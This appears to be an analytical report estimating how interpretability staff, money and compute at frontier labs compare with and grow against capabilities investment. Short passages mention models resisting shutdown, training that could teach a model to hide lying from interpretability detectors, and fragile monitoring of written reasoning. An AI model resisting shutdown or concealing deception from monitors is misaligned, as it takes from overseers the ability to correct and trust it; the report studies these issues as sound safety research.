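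Most of the money in these totals has little to do with making frontier models more capable, so using them as the denominator would make interpretability look misleadingly small. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute for research, training and customers combined. Much of the rest runs other companies' products.

Spending is also hard to assign to a single year, because a company pays for a data centre at the start and uses it for years. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the building and its equipment last five years, the yearly cost is $8.5 billion, made up of $7.6 billion for construction and equipment and $0.9 billion for operation. Counting all $38 billion in the first year would put that year's cost at $38.9 billion, more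 than four times as much.

Adding industry investment to the labs' own costs would also count some money twice. Microsoft, for example, invests in a data centre and then charges OpenAI enough rent to recover what it spent. An analyst should count either the investment or the rent. The rent is better for a comparison with a lab's interpretability team, because it measures what the lab itself used in a given year.

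Anthropic's future commitments are an even worse guide to yearly spending. Some of the contracts last up to 20 years, and the total depends on which ones are included. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, while Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion. A week later, Rijo reported a total of $895.4 billion from the amended filing. At the third quarter's rate of nearly $40 billion a year, that total would pay for more than 22 years of compute.

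Funds raised are also a poor measure of spending on capabilities, because a company may not have spent the money yet. According to Parekh, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than six times its operating costs for the period.

### Headcounts

Disclosed figures show that Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Its headcount multiplied by about 2.7 each year over that period.

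The other two labs do not appear to publish their headcounts regularly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By about September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, but far fewer than Google DeepMind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's annual revenue was about $6.5 million per employee. If its revenue was at least as high then as in 2025, OpenAI would have had at least 2,000 employees, and probably many more, since its revenue had been growing fast.

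Epoch AI warns that a headcount may be months old when it is published, which matters for a company whose staff nearly triples in a year. Its staff database also tries to count only full-time, permanent employees, so it leaves out the part-time contractors who prepare training data, although their work makes models more capable. Epoch AI explains that headcounts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to compare. OpenAI's total includes support staff such as accountants and recruiters, whereas people doing the same jobs for Google DeepMind may be employed by Google, and some people at Google who work on AI products are not in the lab.

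### From all staff to capabilities staff

Most of a lab's employees don't do capabilities work, and the proportion who do is not public, though job advertisements give some idea of it. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the vacancies the labs advertised in early March 2026 by type of work. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent.

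Applying Anthropic's percentages to its 5,300 employees gives a lower and an upper estimate of its capabilities staff. Counting only the 12 percent in research gives about 640, which is probably too low because capabilities work also needs engineers who keep training runs going, build practice environments for models and prepare data. Counting everyone outside sales gives about 3,660, which is certainly too high because it includes lawyers, accountants and product designers.

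A middle estimate might assume that half of the employees outside sales do capabilities work, though no data support that fraction. This gives about 1,830 people. The same assumption gives about 390 people at the end of 2024, using the 17 percent sales share from the following March. Capabilities staff would then have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, a little more slowly than the whole company, because Anthropic's sales staff grew faster.

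Vacancies show who a company is trying to hire, who may differ from its existing staff. Anthropic began as a research company, so researchers probably made up a larger share of its staff than of its vacancies, especially in the early years. If so, the upper end of the range was closer to the truth in 2024 than in 2026, and capabilities staff have grown more slowly than the middle estimate suggests. Denain and Hutcheson add that a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

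Safety researchers also have to be subtracted from the total, which has little effect on the broad estimate of 3,660 but a large effect on the narrow estimate of 640. If the 13 safety-related teams that Arb Research listed at Anthropic averaged 12 people each, subtracting those 156 people would reduce the narrow estimate to about 480.

Personnel expense is a complicated measure because much of its growth comes from the value of Anthropic's shares. It rose 486 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $3.152 billion. Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the increase to stock-based pay and $510 million to cash pay, and linked both to growth in headcount. But headcount explains only part of the increase. If headcount grew steadily, the company had about 3,200 employees on average in the first half of 2026, 2.7 times as many as a year before, while personnel expense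 was 5.9 times as high.

The same assumption implies that each employee cost Anthropic about $2 million a year, more than the $1.5 million per person in the high estimate of its interpretability budget. Any ratio of interpretability pay to capabilities pay should therefore count shares the same way for both groups. Counting only interpretability researchers' salaries while including everyone else's shares would make interpretability look too small.

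Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. Headcounts do not include this use.

### How fast each measure has grown

The table lists the available growth figures. "Disclosed" figures are those the company published or that follow directly from numbers it published. "Reported" figures come from journalists who saw or were told about private documents. "Estimated" figures depend on an outsider's assumptions. The table gives no growth rate for OpenAI's costs because its reported accounts cover only one year.

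| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 2.7 times | Disclosed |
| Anthropic, capabilities staff | 390 (end of 2024) | 1,830 (September 2026) | 2.4 times | Estimated |
| Anthropic, personnel expense | $0.54 billion (first half of 2025) | $3.15 billion (first half of 2026) | 5.9 times | Disclosed |
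| Anthropic, total operating cost | $3.3 billion (first half of 2025) | $17.0 billion (first half of 2026) | 5.2 times | Disclosed |
| Anthropic, all compute | $2.3 billion (first half of 2025) | $8.9 billion (first half of 2026) | 3.8 times | Disclosed |
| Anthropic, all compute, longer period | $433 million (2023) | nearly $40 billion (third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate) | about 4 times | Estimated |
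| Anthropic, R&D compute | $1.3 billion (first half of 2025) | $6.5 billion (first half of 2026) | 5 times | Estimated |
| OpenAI, total costs | | $34 billion (2025) | | Reported |
| OpenAI, all compute | $17 billion (2025) | $50 billion (2026, planned) | 3 times | Estimated |
| OpenAI, electrical power of its compute | 0.2 gigawatts (end of 2023) | 1.9 gigawatts (end of 2025) | 3.1 times | Disclosed |
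| OpenAI, computing power in H100s | 103,000 (end of 2023) | 1.74 million (end of 2025) | 4.1 times | Estimated |
| Hyperscalers' investment | $140.6 billion (fourth quarter of 2025) | $156.1 billion (first quarter of 2026) | 1.5 times, if it continued | Estimated |

OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more work per unit of power. Measuring capabilities in gigawatts would therefore miss some of the growth. Anthropic's staff grew more slowly than its compute, so comparing headcounts alone would miss more.

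## Calculating the ratios and their growth

Anthropic is the only frontier lab with enough public figures for a rough estimate of all three input ratios: staff, money and compute. In the ratios below, the staff figures are for roughly September 2026, and the money and compute figures are annual rates, calculated by doubling the figures for the first half of that year. Each denominator excludes Anthropic's safety work.

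### Staff, money and compute at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has an estimated 17 to 60 FTE, with a middle estimate of 40. Its capabilities staff could number 480, counting only researchers, or about 3,500, counting everyone outside sales and the safety teams, with a middle estimate of 1,830. Dividing the smallest interpretability estimate by the largest capabilities estimate gives a staff ratio of 0.5 percent, and dividing the largest interpretability estimate by the smallest capabilities estimate gives 12.5 percent. The middle estimates give 2.2 percent. The 12.5 percent figure is too high, because the 60 would include engineers and the 480 do not. Dividing 60 by 1,830 instead gives 3.3 percent.

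The money ratio has to be calculated with higher pay for the interpretability team than the earlier budget assumed. The denominator, R&D expense, almost certainly includes employees' shares, so the numerator must use the same $2 million a year per person. That puts the team's annual pay at $34 million, $80 million or $120 million.

The team's compute must be added to that. It is still $3 million in the low case. In the middle and high cases, it is a thirteenth and a fifth of the 6 percent of R&D compute that goes to safety, or $60 million and $156 million if R&D compute is $13 billion a year. Total interpretability spending is therefore $37 million, $140 million or $276 million. Capabilities spending is about $18.2 billion, or $16.5 billion if safety takes up 15 percent of R&D expense instead of 6.

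For the compute ratio, the denominator is the 94 percent of R&D compute that did not go to safety, or about $12.2 billion.

| Input ratio, Anthropic, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 17 ÷ 3,500 = 0.5% | 40 ÷ 1,830 = 2.2% | 60 ÷ 480 = 12.5% |
| Money | $37 million ÷ $18.2 billion = 0.2% | $140 million ÷ $18.2 billion = 0.8% | $276 million ÷ $16.5 billion = 1.7% |
| Compute | $3 million ÷ $12.2 billion = 0.02% | $60 million ÷ $12.2 billion = 0.5% | $156 million ÷ $12.2 billion = 1.3% |

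All of these are estimates, and a low or high figure requires several assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. The middle and high compute ratios would stay the same if the $13 billion were wrong, since both sides of each ratio are shares of it. The $13 billion figure has some outside support. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share of the first-half compute bill spent on serving customers at less than a third. Even a full third would leave $6.0 billion for other uses, close to the $6.5 billion estimated for R&D.

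In the middle estimates, the staff ratio is more than four times the compute ratio, because each interpretability researcher uses about $1.5 million of compute a year and each member of the capabilities staff uses about $6.7 million. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's measurements, Anthropic said that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not show how much effort goes into it. However, Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

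### Goodfire's funding and four days of compute

Comparing Goodfire's funding with Anthropic's computing costs is striking but misleading. Goodfire had raised $207 million by February 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, which EconoTimes took from the share prospectus, was $8.945 billion for the 181 days from January to June, or $49.4 million a day. Goodfire's total funding would therefore have covered about four days of Anthropic's computing.

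One problem is that the $207 million has to cover three and a half to four and a half years, counting from the first round in August 2024 and assuming that the latest round lasts two or three years.

A day of Anthropic's computing is also a poor unit because its cost changes so quickly. At the company's rate in the first half of 2025, Goodfire's $207 million would have covered 16 days. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment-research firm, gives the compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 as $9.863 billion. At that rate, the same $207 million would last less than two days.

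The two sides also cover different things. Anthropic's expense includes the cost of serving customers but not researchers' pay, while Goodfire has to pay its researchers out of the money it raises. A fairer comparison uses a year of spending on both sides, with the $18.2 billion estimate for capabilities as the denominator:

- Goodfire probably spends $50 million to $75 million in 2026.
- Dividing by $18.2 billion gives 0.3 to 0.4 percent.
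- This equals 1 to 1.5 days of Anthropic's capabilities spending.

The original comparison therefore overstated Goodfire's relative size by a factor of about three to four, since four days is 1.1 percent of a year. The corrected figure still compares only one startup with one lab and excludes spending by the rest of the field. Goodfire's estimated budget is about a third to a half of the middle estimate for Anthropic's interpretability team.

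Funds raised can mislead in the other direction, by inflating the interpretability total. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it listed safety and interpretability research first among the expected uses, ahead of more compute and new products. It gave no amounts, so none of the $65 billion can be counted as interpretability funding.

### Doubling times and the change in the ratio

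A quantity that grows at a constant yearly rate *g* doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At McAleese's 21 percent growth rate, the number of technical safety staff doubles every 3.6 years. A commenter on his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, and at 35 percent it would double every 2.3 years.

The yearly change in the ratio is one growth factor divided by the other. Dividing 1.21 by 1.35 gives 0.896, so the ratio falls by about 10 percent a year. Over five years it falls by 42 percent, because 0.896 to the fifth power is 0.58. For interpretability alone, the growth rate calculated from McAleese's ten groups was 32 percent a year, which means doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, the ratio would fall by only 2 percent a year and 11 percent over five years.

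The table shows the ratio after five years for the whole range of the commenter's guess, with a starting value of 100.

| Interpretability staff growth | Capabilities staff grow 30% a year | 35% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% a year (all technical safety) | 70 | 58 | 48 |
| 32% a year (the ten interpretability groups) | 108 | 89 | 75 |

If the 2.2 percent ratio estimated for Anthropic fell to 58 percent of its starting value, it would be 1.3 percent, or 2.0 percent if it fell to 89 percent of that value.

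The guess of 30 to 40 percent a year may be too low for the frontier labs. According to a passage the commenter quoted, OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 when the passage was written, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers published each year was doubling every two years. The growth in papers is 41 percent a year, and tripling over four years is 32 percent a year, but OpenAI's tenfold growth over four years is 78 percent a year. Anthropic's total headcount grew faster still, by a factor of 2.7 a year from the end of 2024 to September 2026. Headcounts include sales staff, so they exaggerate the growth in capabilities work, but probably not by enough to bring these labs down to 35 percent.

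The trend in staff ratios is less clear for Anthropic alone. Its interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, and the middle estimate of its capabilities staff at the end of that year was 390, a ratio of 4.4 percent. By September 2026 the middle estimate of the ratio had halved to 2.2 percent. The team would have needed 80 people to keep the ratio at 4.4 percent, and the high estimate of its size was 60. But the 390 comes from assuming that only half of the 780 employees outside sales did capabilities work. If all of them did in 2024 and only half did in 2026, the ratio was 2.2 percent both times.

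### Spending

The ratio declines faster when measured by spending. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.808 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.381 billion in the same period of 2025. That is a 4.3-fold increase, or a doubling in just under six months. The company's R&D compute, which is closer to capabilities spending, grew about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

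If interpretability spending grew by 32 percent, in line with staff, its ratio to R&D compute would fall by 74 percent in a year. This probably overstates the fall, because pay and compute per researcher have also been rising. Goodfire's estimated spending, which includes both, rose from between $15 million and $38 million in 2025 to between $50 million and $75 million in 2026. The midpoints of those ranges imply 2.4-fold growth, which would cut the ratio by about half. If Goodfire's spending was at the bottom of its range in 2025 and the top in 2026, it grew fivefold, as R&D compute did, and the ratio stayed the same.

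Unlike the staff growth rates in the table, these growth rates can't sensibly be extended over five years. Growing fivefold each year for five years would take Anthropic's R&D compute from $13 billion to about $40 trillion a year, more than US GDP. Growth in capabilities spending has to slow well before then, although the ratio could fall a long way first.

### Which assumption matters most

In the starting case, interpretability staff grew by 32 percent a year from 2021 to 2025 and capabilities staff grew by 35 percent, so the ratio of interpretability to capabilities staff fell by about 2 percent a year. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each matters. The exception is the comparison of ways to estimate the size of young groups, which also starts in 2022, when three such groups already existed.

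| Assumption | Options | Ratio after one year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | All technical safety staff, or the ten interpretability groups | 90% to 98% | 1.1 |
| Starting year | 2021, 2022, 2023 or 2024 | 74% to 101% | 1.4 |
| Past size of young groups | Present size from founding, or steady growth from one person | 95% to 156% | 1.6 |
| Denominator | The 35% guess, or Anthropic's capabilities staff, which grew 2.4 times a year | 55% to 98% | 1.8 |

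The choice of denominator affects the results most, but only slightly more than the assumption about young groups. Measuring capabilities by Anthropic's R&D compute would lower the bottom figure from 55 to 26 percent, and the denominator would then matter much more than that assumption. Anthropic's figures start in late 2024, so the periods do not match exactly, and Anthropic has grown unusually fast.

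The starting year matters mainly because McAleese's method shows no growth between 2024 and 2025. Starting in any of the three earlier years gives 95 to 101 percent.

Of the assumptions in the table, only the one about young groups can change the ratio from falling to rising quickly. The ratio fell by 13 percent between 2022 and 2025 if each group had its present size from its founding, but almost quadrupled if each grew steadily from one person. Since the present-size assumption overstates Anthropic's early team, interpretability staff probably grew faster than 32 percent a year. The ratio would rise if that faster growth were compared with the 35 percent guess, but the guess may be too low.

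The denominator also makes the most difference to the staff ratio in a single year. Keeping Anthropic's capabilities staff at 1,830 and varying the interpretability team from 17 to 60 changes the ratio from 0.9 to 3.3 percent, a factor of 3.5. Keeping the team at 40 and varying the capabilities staff from 480 to 3,500 changes it from 8.3 to 1.1 percent, a factor of more than 7. Narrowing the range would require a better count of Anthropic's capabilities staff. In the funding ratio, interpretability spending is the more uncertain figure, because its estimates of $37 million and $276 million differ by a factor of 7.5, while the possible denominators differ by a factor of only about 5.

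### Published ratios

Anthropic's figure of 6 percent, which covers all its safety compute in one week of July, has the clearest source of the published ratios. News reports such as the one in EconoTimes repeat it from the company's September 2026 post, so they do not confirm it independently. Dividing safety compute by capabilities compute alone gives 6.4 percent, roughly 13 times the middle estimate for interpretability. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if companies coordinate to slow down AI development.

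That 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute, while the 1 to 2 percent that the *New Yorker* reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team is a share of all the company's compute, including what it used to serve customers. R&D used an estimated 73 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so its safety share of all compute was about 4.4 percent. That is still higher than the OpenAI figure, but it covers every safety team at Anthropic in 2026, while OpenAI's covers one team that closed in 2024.

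A well-known staff ratio comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers, or about 300 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher. The first figure matches McAleese's 2022 estimate for technical safety. To support the second, Aschenbrenner cited a single machine-learning conference that he said 30,000 people had attended.

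This compares specialists at a short list of organisations with everyone in the world who does machine-learning research, including students who never work on a frontier model. A similarly broad count of safety researchers would be far larger: Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who wrote safety and ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, about 70 times Aschenbrenner's 300. Dividing the central estimate of 140 interpretability staff in 2025 by 100,000 gives 0.14 percent. This is about a sixteenth of the middle staff ratio for Anthropic, and nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of denominator.

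*Field Building Analysis*, a web page that collects figures about the AI safety community, puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million a year in 2024, citing another page, *Overview of AI Safety Funding*. The total covers donations to AI safety in general, so interpretability grants are only part of it, and it excludes the labs' own spending. At the first-half rate for 2026, 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute is worth about $780 million a year, at least six times as much. A ratio of philanthropic funding to capabilities spending would therefore miss most of the money that goes into safety. *Field Building Analysis* also gives a figure of 600 technical safety staff, but it is taken from McAleese's estimate.

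In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job, then publish the split between capabilities and other work. They illustrate this disclosure with an example company that spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities R&D. The figure is not a measurement, though it is close to the 68 percent that the estimates above imply for Anthropic.

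With extra auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could be kept to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to show whether a company had cut its capabilities work from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, as in their example of a slowdown. But the error would be too large to work out interpretability's share by subtraction, since the middle estimate for Anthropic is about half a percent of R&D compute. Companies would have to log interpretability separately.

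## Judging whether interpretability is falling behind or catching up

A falling input ratio shows only that interpretability effort is growing more slowly than investment in capabilities. Researchers could still understand each new model better than the last, because a model that costs twice as much to build may not take twice as much work to understand. Judging whether interpretability is catching up therefore requires two more quantities. The first is productivity, the amount of understanding researchers get from a given amount of effort. The second is needed work, the effort it would take with today's methods to understand the newest models well enough for a stated purpose, such as detecting most of their problems.

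Interpretability is catching up if growth in effort plus growth in productivity exceeds growth in needed work. Simple addition works for small growth rates. For larger ones the exact condition is

(1 + effort growth) × (1 + productivity growth) > 1 + growth in needed work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that interpretability effort grows by 30 percent a year while capabilities spending doubles each year. The ratio of interpretability effort to capabilities spending then falls by 35 percent a year (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65). The table shows how the share of needed work that researchers complete changes under three assumptions about how the doubling affects the amount of work needed.

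| Needed work grows with | Needed work after a year | Share of needed work done, without productivity growth | Productivity growth required to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth root of spending | 1.19 times | Rises 9% | None |
| The square root of spending | 1.41 times | Falls 8% | 9% a year |
| Spending itself | 2 times | Falls 35% | 54% a year |

Even if interpretability researchers become no more productive, the field is catching up as long as the amount of work needed grows more slowly than capabilities spending raised to the power of 0.38. If the work needed grows with the fourth root of spending, for example, the ratio of interpretability inputs to capabilities spending falls to 12 percent of its starting value over five years, but the share of needed work that researchers complete rises by more than half.

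Catching up can still take too long. If researchers started with a tenth of the needed work done and gained 9 percent a year, they would need about 26 years to close the gap, far longer than the five to ten years in which Amodei hoped to have his "MRI for AI".

Anthropic has been growing much faster than the lab in this example. Its R&D compute grew about fivefold in a year, which would multiply the interpretability work needed by 1.5 under the fourth-root assumption and by 2.2 under the square-root one. The 32 percent growth in interpretability staff falls short of both, but Goodfire's estimated 2.4-fold growth in spending slightly exceeds both. Whether interpretability seems to be keeping up can therefore depend on whether effort is measured by staff or spending, even before anyone has estimated productivity.

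### How fast needed work grows

One recent measurement gives a rough idea of how the amount of interpretability work needed depends on a model's size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group that posts on LessWrong, measured how many neurons, a network's individual computing units, a model needs to process each piece of text. The group switched off the least active neurons and found how many had to stay on for the model's prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

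Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest, with 27 billion, needed about 286,000. The number of neurons needed therefore grew 20-fold as model size grew 100-fold, so it scaled with the 0.66 power of size. Growth was slowest in IBM's Granite family, at roughly the 0.24 power.

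These powers relate the number of active neurons to model size, not spending. If developers increase training data in proportion to a model's size, training compute grows with the square of the size, so the powers halve to between 0.12 and 0.33 when measured against compute. Both are below the 0.38 at which interpretability breaks even in the example above. But the number of active neurons is only a proxy for the work of understanding a model. If researchers had to understand how each pair of neurons interacts, the Gemma figure would double to 0.66 and interpretability would fall behind. The group also tested no models with more than 35 billion parameters, and the frontier labs' models are probably far larger.

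The amount of interpretability work needed also depends on how complete an explanation has to be, and better models may raise that standard. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between safety researchers, makes this argument. One way to score an explanation is to replace part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measure how much of the model's performance remains. On this scale, a small old model such as GPT-2 is already most of the way from a deliberately impaired model to GPT-4. One participant calculated that an explanation covering less than about 98 percent of GPT-4's performance might describe only what GPT-3.5 could already do, and so could miss whatever makes GPT-4 dangerous. At the time, one of the best explanations of a single model component covered 77 percent on a loose reading and 30 to 40 percent on a stricter one.

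Another participant replied that the safety-relevant difference between two models probably lies in a few places where the better one gets something right and the other doesn't. If so, researchers could concentrate on those places, and the amount of work needed would grow slowly. Nobody has settled this disagreement, and it matters more to judging whether interpretability is falling behind or catching up than most of the uncertainty in the staff counts does.

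New models may also appear more often. If researchers had to start again with every release, a lab that went from one release a year to two would double the interpretability work needed. But some work probably carries over. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports experiments on open models in which further training reused functions that neurons had already acquired, so labels for a base model's neurons may stay useful for its later versions. A model trained from scratch would still need new labels.

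### Scarce compute and Nanda's change of view

Interpretability staff also need compute to run the models they study, and a lab may prefer to use its chips for training or for customers. Suppose staff and compute contribute equally to results, and staff grow by 30 percent while compute stays the same. Output then grows by a factor of 1.14, the square root of 1.3, which is too little even for the fourth-root case. The complaints about compute from OpenAI's Superalignment team show that such a shortage can happen at a frontier lab, although interpretability was only part of the team's work.

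Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is one of the best-informed people to doubt that the field will finish in time. He once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely, but by July 2025, according to Wiblin, he thought this was probably impossible before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. He had gone from seeing the field as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

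He did not conclude that interpretability had failed. He thinks tools that are moderately reliable at finding deception would be very useful alongside other safeguards. Wiblin describes the more modest aim as identifying 90 percent of the concepts a model uses, 90 percent of the time. That takes much less work than a complete explanation, so interpretability could be falling behind on full understanding while catching up on this easier goal.

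Other methods can also reduce the amount of interpretability work needed. Nanda's team investigated a report that models resisted being shut down, and began by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The model seemed to think that a shutdown would stop it finishing its maths problems. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the problems, the resistance disappeared, and they ended the project without using any mechanistic tools. Nanda calls written reasoning a very fragile source of information and warns against making it impossible to monitor. If it became less informative, interpretability researchers would have to take on work that simple methods now handle.

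Nanda's forecast may be too pessimistic, mainly because he gave the interview more than a year before Goodfire and Anthropic published their late-2026 work on neurons.

### Cheaper methods

For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were too muddled to study directly, since one neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so they trained sparse autoencoders to pick out clearer features. This extra step is expensive. Training and storage for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 cost an estimated $3 million.

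Researchers may often be able to study a model's neurons directly, without training an autoencoder first. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that only a small number of neurons matter to a model's activity at any one time, about as few as with autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

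Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence from a different open model. AI agents wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and a second AI system used each description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the comparison was with random text.

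This kind of prediction test matters because a plausible explanation can be worthless. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce convincing explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. Counting published explanations would therefore be a bad way to measure productivity.

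Anthropic's results support the same conclusion as Goodfire's. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The companion post tests neurons on safety work. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore look like a low-effort substitute for existing tools, though not always a better one.

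The evidence still comes from open models. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some do. The inneratom-ai group also found that the model in Goodfire's follow-up looks less sparse when the count includes a part of the network that Goodfire left alone. Goodfire kept 7.8 percent of the neurons it ranked, while the group had to keep 12 percent in its wider count for the same loss of accuracy.

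Cheaper methods save a lab little money, since $3 million is about 2 percent of the middle estimate of Anthropic's yearly interpretability spending. The larger gain would be in researchers' time. If working with neurons brought a one-time doubling of productivity, it would make up for about eight years of shortfall in the square-root case, where productivity has to grow by 9 percent a year. If needed work grew as fast as spending, it would cover only about a year and seven months.

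### Commercial demand and intentional design

Paying customers can increase interpretability effort faster than safety budgets alone would. Goodfire's total funding grew from $57 million to $207 million in a single round, and the company says it has worked with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. But customers pay for work on their own problems. Goodfire's Alzheimer's work, for example, helps people understand frontier models only if the methods transfer to those models.

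Some customers want better models, so the same work might count as both interpretability and capabilities investment. In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, sets out a plan to use interpretability during training. In his example, ordinary training on maths solutions written in pirate slang teaches a model both maths and pirate speech. Interpretability tools can break each update to the model into labelled parts, such as "maths" and "pirate speech", and a further algorithm can then keep the first and discard the second. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn it.

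McGrath expects this approach to let models train on fewer examples and get a "dramatically better" return from additional compute, which would be a capabilities gain. He also expects it to help align models with human values, and presents it as a way to speed up alignment while others race towards superintelligence. He denies that Goodfire is trying to build AI that improves itself.

Counting dual-purpose work as both interpretability and capabilities spending hardly changes the ratio between them, because capabilities spending is so much larger. The middle estimates for Anthropic are $140 million for interpretability and $18.2 billion for capabilities, a ratio of about 0.8 percent. If half of the interpretability money went to dual-purpose work, adding that $70 million to capabilities as well would leave the ratio at about 0.8 percent, while counting it only as capabilities would halve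 the ratio to 0.4 percent. An analyst should therefore report the ratio with and without dual-purpose work in the interpretability figure, and worry much less about whether to add it to the capabilities figure.

Interpretability research could produce capabilities gains worth much more than the research costs. If a technique made all of Anthropic's capabilities spending 1 percent more productive, the gain would be worth $182 million a year, more than the whole interpretability budget in the middle estimate. More capable models would then need more interpretability work. In the fourth-root example, however, interpretability would have to make capabilities spending 43 percent more productive every year to cancel its own gains, so a small boost to capabilities would not decide whether interpretability catches up.

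Using interpretability in training could also make it less useful as a check. If developers train a model until their tools no longer detect lying, the model may have stopped lying or may only have learned to represent lies in a way the tools miss. Goodfire's work on hallucinations tried to avoid this by running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model, which the training could not change. The detector reportedly still worked on the newly trained model. McGrath also suggests using tools that need little compute for training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. He acknowledges that these solutions are hypothetical and that both sets of tools may miss the same things. His split still offers a workable counting rule, in which tools used in training would count as both interpretability and capabilities work, and tools reserved for testing would count only as interpretability.

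### AI systems that do research

Automation could change every term in the condition at once. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

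In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International describes as the lab's chief, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The lab's assessment may therefore be changing.

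Anthropic's figure is a share of the work, while Google DeepMind's concerns the speed of progress, so both reports could be right. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). A larger speed-up would require AI to also help with the work that people lead.

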